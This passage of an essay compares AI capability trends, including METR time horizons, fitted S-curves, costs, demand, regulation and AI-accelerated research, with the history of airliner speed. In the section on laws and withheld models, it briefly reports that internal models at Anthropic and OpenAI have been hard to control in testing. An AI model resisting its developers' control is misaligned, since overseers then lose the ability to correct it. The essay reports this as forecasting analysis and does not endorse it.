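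He was right about clock speed. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 6.2 GHz in 2024, a rise of about 2.5 percent a year. But he was wrong about AI progress, which he said serious researchers would describe as "slow and linear". Developers now train AI on chips with thousands of small cores working at once, so computing power kept growing after clock speed slowed.

In November 2024 the columnist Parmy Olson compared AI's progress to that of airliners in the Taipei Times. OpenAI and Google were reportedly getting smaller gains from each new model. Olson expected AI to follow an S-curve and then improve in other ways, as airliners had become safer and cheaper to run.

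Two months earlier, OpenAI had released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Olson mentioned them as a possible new path, and they soon mattered more than the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of AI capability and finds that progress sped up on three of them. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may be slower elsewhere. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code.

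Olson may have been right that one method was nearing its limit. Propellers similarly reached their limit in the 1940s, just as jets arrived.

### When is a model good enough?

*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) takes up Cegłowski's story and asks when better models will stop being worth their rising cost. Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, finds it hard to imagine large benefits from improvement in areas where models are already helpful. He retells a programmer's account of asking Fable, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a small visual bug in an app. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

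He also cites reports that small models that run on ordinary home computers now nearly match the best models of late 2025 as coding assistants. He suggests that developers put their effort into shrinking models that are good enough instead of building larger ones.

This argument works best for easy tasks. As Raffel points out, nobody needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics to get a taco recipe. For harder work, the argument needs evidence from tests that today's models can do the work at all.

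### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to arguments of this kind in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He accepts that the airspeed record followed an S-curve and that AI progress will eventually flatten, but denies that this shows when. Forecasters have often expected trends to level off sooner than they did. Year after year, official forecasts predicted that solar power's growth would level off at once, but it kept increasing. Alexander's examples are all of forecasters who expected a trend to end too early, but around 1960 much of the aircraft industry made the opposite mistake and expected cruise speeds to keep rising.

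His main example is a curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted to data from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model it then fits

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the AI usually works several times faster than a person.

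METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Ge and his co-authors, at the University of Pennsylvania, instead fitted a logistic curve to 15 models released between February 2019 and November 2025, each among the best of its time. The curve's turning point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve had a typical error of about 5 minutes (mean squared error 27), compared with about 18 minutes (mean squared error 340) for METR's exponential.

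The comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two. They also fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Using minutes makes the fit depend almost entirely on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A 10 percent error on a 150-minute horizon adds 225 to the squared error, but overestimating a 5-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 25. Ge and colleagues say they aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

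Even so, on that curve the ceiling is twice the height at the turning point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after that date, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly have been above four and a half hours. The table shows METR's measurements.

| METR first published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
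| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others | About a working week |

The horizon for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was already slightly above the ceiling when the paper appeared in February 2026. Two weeks later, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so even the low end was above the curve.

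The November figure comes from an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

Ge and colleagues also tried a more elaborate model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. The first curve reached its midpoint in November 2024, the month of Olson's column, and they projected that the second would do so in June 2026. Their model stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026. That trend, starting from GPT-5, gives a horizon of roughly six hours in June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its final strength, so the horizon could at most about double, to around 12 hours, which is less than a third of a working week.

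The idea behind the two-part model may still be sound. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered turning points keeps growing until the last of them flattens. If this describes AI, progress depends on new methods arriving in time, much as Loftin thought it did for aircraft. Data on past models cannot show when the next method will arrive.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not fitting S-curves, because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. But extrapolating the exponential also went wrong. The trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, with more than a month of the year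 left.

These measurements are much less exact than a speed record. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current pace. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer tasks.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises steadily above 30 minutes, so this finding does not explain the recent growth in horizons.

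### Will the trend last as long again?

Alexander proposes a default for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. This rule, which he calls Lindy's Law, assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. Then T / L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within another t years if T / L is greater than T / (T + t), so

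chance of ending within t years = 1 − T / (T + t) = t / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019. After seven years, the chance that it ends within another two is 2/9, or 22 percent. The chance reaches half when the additional time equals the time already elapsed, so the median forecast is another seven years.

The table applies the rule to AI and to aircraft.

| Trend | Date of forecast | Chance of ending | Outcome |
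|---|---|---|---|
| AI since 2019 | 2026 | 22% by 2028 | Not yet known |
| Reasoning models since 2024 | 2026 | 50% by 2028 | Not yet known |
| Absolute speed record since 1903 | 1965 | 15% by 1976 | Ended |
| Jet speed record since 1945 | 1965 | 35% by 1976 | Ended |
| Airliner cruise speed since 1928 | 1962 | 13% by 1967 | Ended |

In 1965 the rule gave a 15 percent chance that the speed record would stop growing by 1976, and a median date of 2027 for the end of growth. A single outcome this unlikely does not refute the rule, since a 15 percent chance comes up about one time in seven.

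A fairer test uses more than one date. Someone who applied the rule every year from 1904 to 1965 would have put the chance of growth ending within 11 years at 33 percent on average. If growth ended in 1965, it did so within 11 years of 12 of those 62 forecasts, or 19 percent. The rule's estimates were too high in the early years, such as the 50 percent chance in 1914 that growth would end by 1925, and too low by the 1960s.

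The answer also depends on what counts as the trend, and the rule gives no basis for choosing a start date. Counting only jets more than doubles the chance for the speed record, and counting only reasoning models does the same for AI.

Alexander offers the rule only for people who know nothing about the cause, and few people in aviation were that uninformed in 1965. The record showed no sign of slowing, since it had grown slightly faster since 1945 than between 1913 and 1939. But anyone who knew that air forces paid for speed, and had stopped ordering faster aircraft, should have put the chance well above 15 percent.

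Good news doesn't change the rule's estimate either. Airliner speed has been flat for 64 years, so the rule gives a 10 / 74, or 14 percent, chance that the plateau ends by 2036, whether or not Boom's new engine works. To do better than the rule, a forecaster has to look at costs, customers and laws.

### What a better model costs

Raffel cites an estimate by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, that the cost of training leading models rises about fivefold each year. He adds that leaked financial documents suggest OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. At that rate, $10 billion becomes $250 billion in two years and $31 trillion in five, about the annual output of the American economy. Spending therefore cannot grow this fast for much longer. When it slows, progress will slow too unless better methods make up the difference.

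Airliners stopped getting faster, however, because each extra dollar bought so little extra speed. Near Mach 0.87, an ordinary airliner burns 13 percent more fuel to fly 2 percent faster. AI developers have recently had a much better return on their spending. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 to 4 months, it grows eight- to tenfold a year, while training costs grow fivefold. If spending explained all of that growth, 13 percent more spending would buy tasks 17 to 19 percent longer. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have bought tasks about 9 percent longer.

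This calculation overstates the effect of spending, because better methods also contributed. A percentage gain in task length is also not worth the same as an equal percentage gain in speed. Still, the figures show no sign of the steep rise in cost that airliners face near Mach 1.

AI and aviation differ even more in how quickly they reduce the resources needed to repeat an old achievement. Raffel reports Epoch AI's estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. The fuel that new jets burn per tonne carried has fallen by about 1 percent a year since 1970, and at that rate it takes nearly 70 years to halve. Concorde burned about 3.7 times as much fuel per seat as a 747. If that figure had halved every eight months, it would have matched the 747's in 15 months. Boom's planned Overture would still burn about as much per seat as Concorde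 did.

Training is also a one-off cost, like designing an aircraft. An AI developer pays for computing each time someone uses a model, as an airline pays for fuel on each flight, but it can spread the training cost over any number of users. If training costs $10 billion, that is $100 per user with 100 million users and $10 with a billion.

Falling costs also help competitors. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report on American firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that have adopted Chinese models they can download and run themselves. The report attributes the models' appeal to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best such model is about three months behind the best publicly available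 closed ones.

A short lead makes it hard to recover the cost of a new model. A developer that spends $10 billion on training and has three months before a cheap rival catches up would need to earn the money back at a rate of $40 billion a year. The true figure is lower because customers don't all switch at once, but the 747 put similar pressure on Concorde. Unlike the 747, which stayed slow, the cheap alternatives to leading AI models keep improving. Rivals that copy the leaders can keep doing so only while the leaders advance.

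### Do customers want better models?

Tests on real work suggest that models are not yet good enough for much of it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), measures how often people judge AI's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best AI initially scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

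Even the best model fails at more than half of these projects, so a client who needs them done has a good reason to want a better one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The evidence from revenue is less clear. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that revenue from July to September was almost three times what it was a year earlier.

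Two flat months at one company could mean that customers are satisfied with what they have, that they have moved to a rival, or that little has changed. Industry-wide figures, split between the newest models and older, cheaper ones, would better show whether customers prefer lower costs to better performance, as airlines did in 2002 when Boeing offered them a choice between speed and lower costs.

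AI models also achieve more in tests than in daily use, much as record flights are faster than scheduled ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolation puts the best models of September 2026 at tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the extrapolated figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. By comparison, the SR-71's record is about four times the speed of an airliner.

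METR's own tests suggest one reason for the gap. Its earlier tasks were self-contained, and a computer could check the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

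AI's weak results in everyday work leave a great deal of room for improvement that customers would pay for. But if developers keep raising test scores without closing the gap between those scores and everyday results, customers may stop paying more for each new model, and progress in useful work could plateau while test scores still rise.

### Laws and models held back

The American ban on supersonic flight over land came after airliner speed had levelled off, so it could only prolong the plateau. Lawmakers have proposed limits on AI while it is still improving quickly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law, that would each let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would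 let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A limit on the growth of capabilities would resemble the 1973 ban, which limited speed as a stand-in for noise. Like that ban, it might outlast its original reason. But an American law would not bind developers elsewhere, and the best Chinese model is only a few months behind.

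Developers may also hold back voluntarily. Axios reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the strongest ones safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

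Aviation had one long halt of this kind, when the Comet's accidents kept it out of service for four years until engineers corrected the fault. A pause in AI could end the same way if researchers learn how to control the models. If they don't, safety concerns could stop the release of better models even though customers want them and developers can afford to build them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

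A faster airliner can save a passenger no more time than the flight takes now. A 5,500 km flight takes 6.1 hours at 900 km/h, so even an instant journey would save only about $380 worth of a passenger's time, at the official average of $62 an hour.

The most money an AI model can save on a task grows with the task's length. If a professional charges $60 an hour, a two-hour task is worth up to $120 and a 40-hour project up to $2,400. Running a weaker model many times doesn't give the same result, because a long project can't simply be cut into separate pieces. METR explains that solving 1,000 one-hour problems is still a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A slower airliner still gets its passengers to New York, but a model that can't finish a project may be worth nothing to the client.

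Raffel's argument still holds for simple uses, where the benefit is as limited as it is for a flight. For long projects, the calculation also leaves out some drawbacks, such as the time someone spends checking the result. AI cannot save more on existing work than that work costs, but that limit is very high, and AI may also do work that nobody could pay people to do.

A second difference is that AI can help to improve AI, whereas an SR-71 could not design its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week investigation with about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between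 March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. Its main measurement gives 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

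Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace takes much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Progress comes from two sources, more computing power and better methods, and their growth rates add up. If computing grows at rate c and methods at rate s, doubling the total without speeding up c means that methods have to grow at

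2(c + s) − c = 2s + c

This is 2 + c / s times the old rate. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times fits c / s between 0.5 and 1. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better methods also requires both researchers' work and computer experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so doubling or tripling the rate requires four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, though people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

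If AI keeps speeding up its own development, extrapolating from past growth will underestimate future progress, rather than overestimate it as it did for airliner speeds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's assessment. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most optimistic version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026. This shows how quickly the evidence changed and how unreliable such models have been.

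The feedback could weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. The pace has roughly doubled despite a shortage of computing for experiments, but the shortage may matter more later. Some new methods may also work only on larger models, in which case faster research could not fully replace more computing. Either problem would make cost matter again, since computing power has to be bought.

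### Models sold and models built

An aircraft manufacturer gains little from an airliner it cannot sell, but an AI laboratory can use an unsold model for its own research. Laboratories could therefore keep building better models even if the models they sell stop improving.

Aviation had a similar division, with air force crews flying several times faster than airliners. Their aircraft did not make the next airliner cheaper, but AI models that companies don't sell might make the next model cheaper if they find better training methods.

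Public releases can already lag behind laboratories' internal models by weeks or months. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, but had made its observations by 23 September. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone who followed only public releases would not have known about that improvement for almost seven weeks. If laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves, as some employees now propose, the delay could become indefinite.

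A long plateau in the models AI companies sell would tend to slow improvement in the models they build, unless the unsold ones earned money in some other way or made research much cheaper. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss from July to September was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so by that measure it spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. If it stopped selling better models, cheaper ones would catch up within months and its revenue would probably fall. It could then keep building larger models only if investors or a government paid, as the British and French governments did for Concorde.

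Conversely, if laboratories stopped making progress, customers might not notice at first, because companies could still release models they had held back. Prices could also keep falling for years as developers found cheaper ways to provide the same abilities, just as fares kept falling long after airliners stopped getting faster. Sales and public test scores would then show the plateau late. The early signs would be inside the laboratories, in the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.
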